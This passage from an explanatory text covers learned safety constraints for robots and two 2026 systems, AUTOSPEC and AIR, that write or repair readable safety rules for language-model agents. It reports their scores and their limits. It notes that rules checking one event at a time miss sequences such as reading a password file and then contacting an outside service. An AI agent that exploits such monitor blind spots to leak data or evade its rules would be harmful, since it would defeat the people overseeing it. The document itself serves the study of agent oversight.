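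These violation rates depend on what the robot does, whereas the requested confidence is the probability that the rule is strict enough. A robot whose rule omits one ban could break that ban on every trip or never come near it. The researchers nonetheless treat the rates as agreeing with the requested confidence.

The guarantee also protects only against rules that are too permissive. A rule that forbids everything would satisfy it, so only the reward target guards against spurious constraints. The ban on the west corridor would pass both tests, because it makes the rule stricter and doesn't reduce the robot's reward until the east corridor closes.

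### Repairing the safety rules of language-model agents

Language-model agents, which run commands and use other software on a person's behalf, often come with readable safety rules written by experts. Such a rule might block any command that deletes files. Like learned constraints, these rules can be too strict or too loose.

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that revises expert rules using recorded sessions that people have labelled safe or unsafe, so it learns from bad behaviour as well as good, unlike a learner trained only on porters doing their job properly. The program collects the sessions that the current rules classify wrongly and looks for properties that distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. It uses these properties to propose edits, tests each edited set of rules on the labelled sessions, and keeps the best one if it improves the score.

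Suppose users keep approving deletions that the rule blocks, and nearly all of those deletions involve temporary files. The program can then change the rule to "block destructive file commands unless they target temporary files". A reviewer can read the new exception and object to it, which would be difficult if the rule were a neural network.

The researchers tested the program on 291 sessions, some from agents that run code and some from simulated agents that act in a physical environment. After four or five rounds of editing, the rules reached an F1 score of 0.98 for code and 0.93 for physical tasks. The program removed up to 94 percent of false alarms and still caught most unsafe sessions.

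An F1 score limits both error rates without determining either:

| | Code | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Largest possible share of unsafe sessions missed | 4% | 13% |
| Largest possible share of alarms that are false | 4% | 13% |

The two maximums can't occur together. If the errors were balanced, the rules for physical tasks would miss 7 percent of unsafe sessions, and 7 percent of their alarms would be false. The F1 score also gives the two errors equal weight, although blocking a harmless command wastes a few seconds and missing a dangerous one can destroy somebody's files. Among rules with similar F1 scores, the program favours those with higher precision, and so fewer false alarms, which means it tends to choose permissive rules.

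It can build rules only from a fixed list of 16 to 24 properties for each type of task, such as "involves a system file" or "near a danger zone". Each rule applies to one event at a time. Ma and colleagues point out that reading a password file and contacting an outside service can each be harmless, but doing one after the other may leak the password. To catch that sequence, someone would have to add a property that records what the agent has already done.

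AIR, another 2026 system that generates safety rules for language-model agents, learns from risky cases. Its developers found that some rules were too specific to their examples and others too abstract. A rule that names the exact command from one incident may miss a slightly different command with the same effect. A rule against "unsafe file operations" may block ordinary work, or leave the agent to decide what counts as unsafe. People can often spot both faults by reading the rules, but there will be no rule to read for a hazard that nobody has met or labelled.
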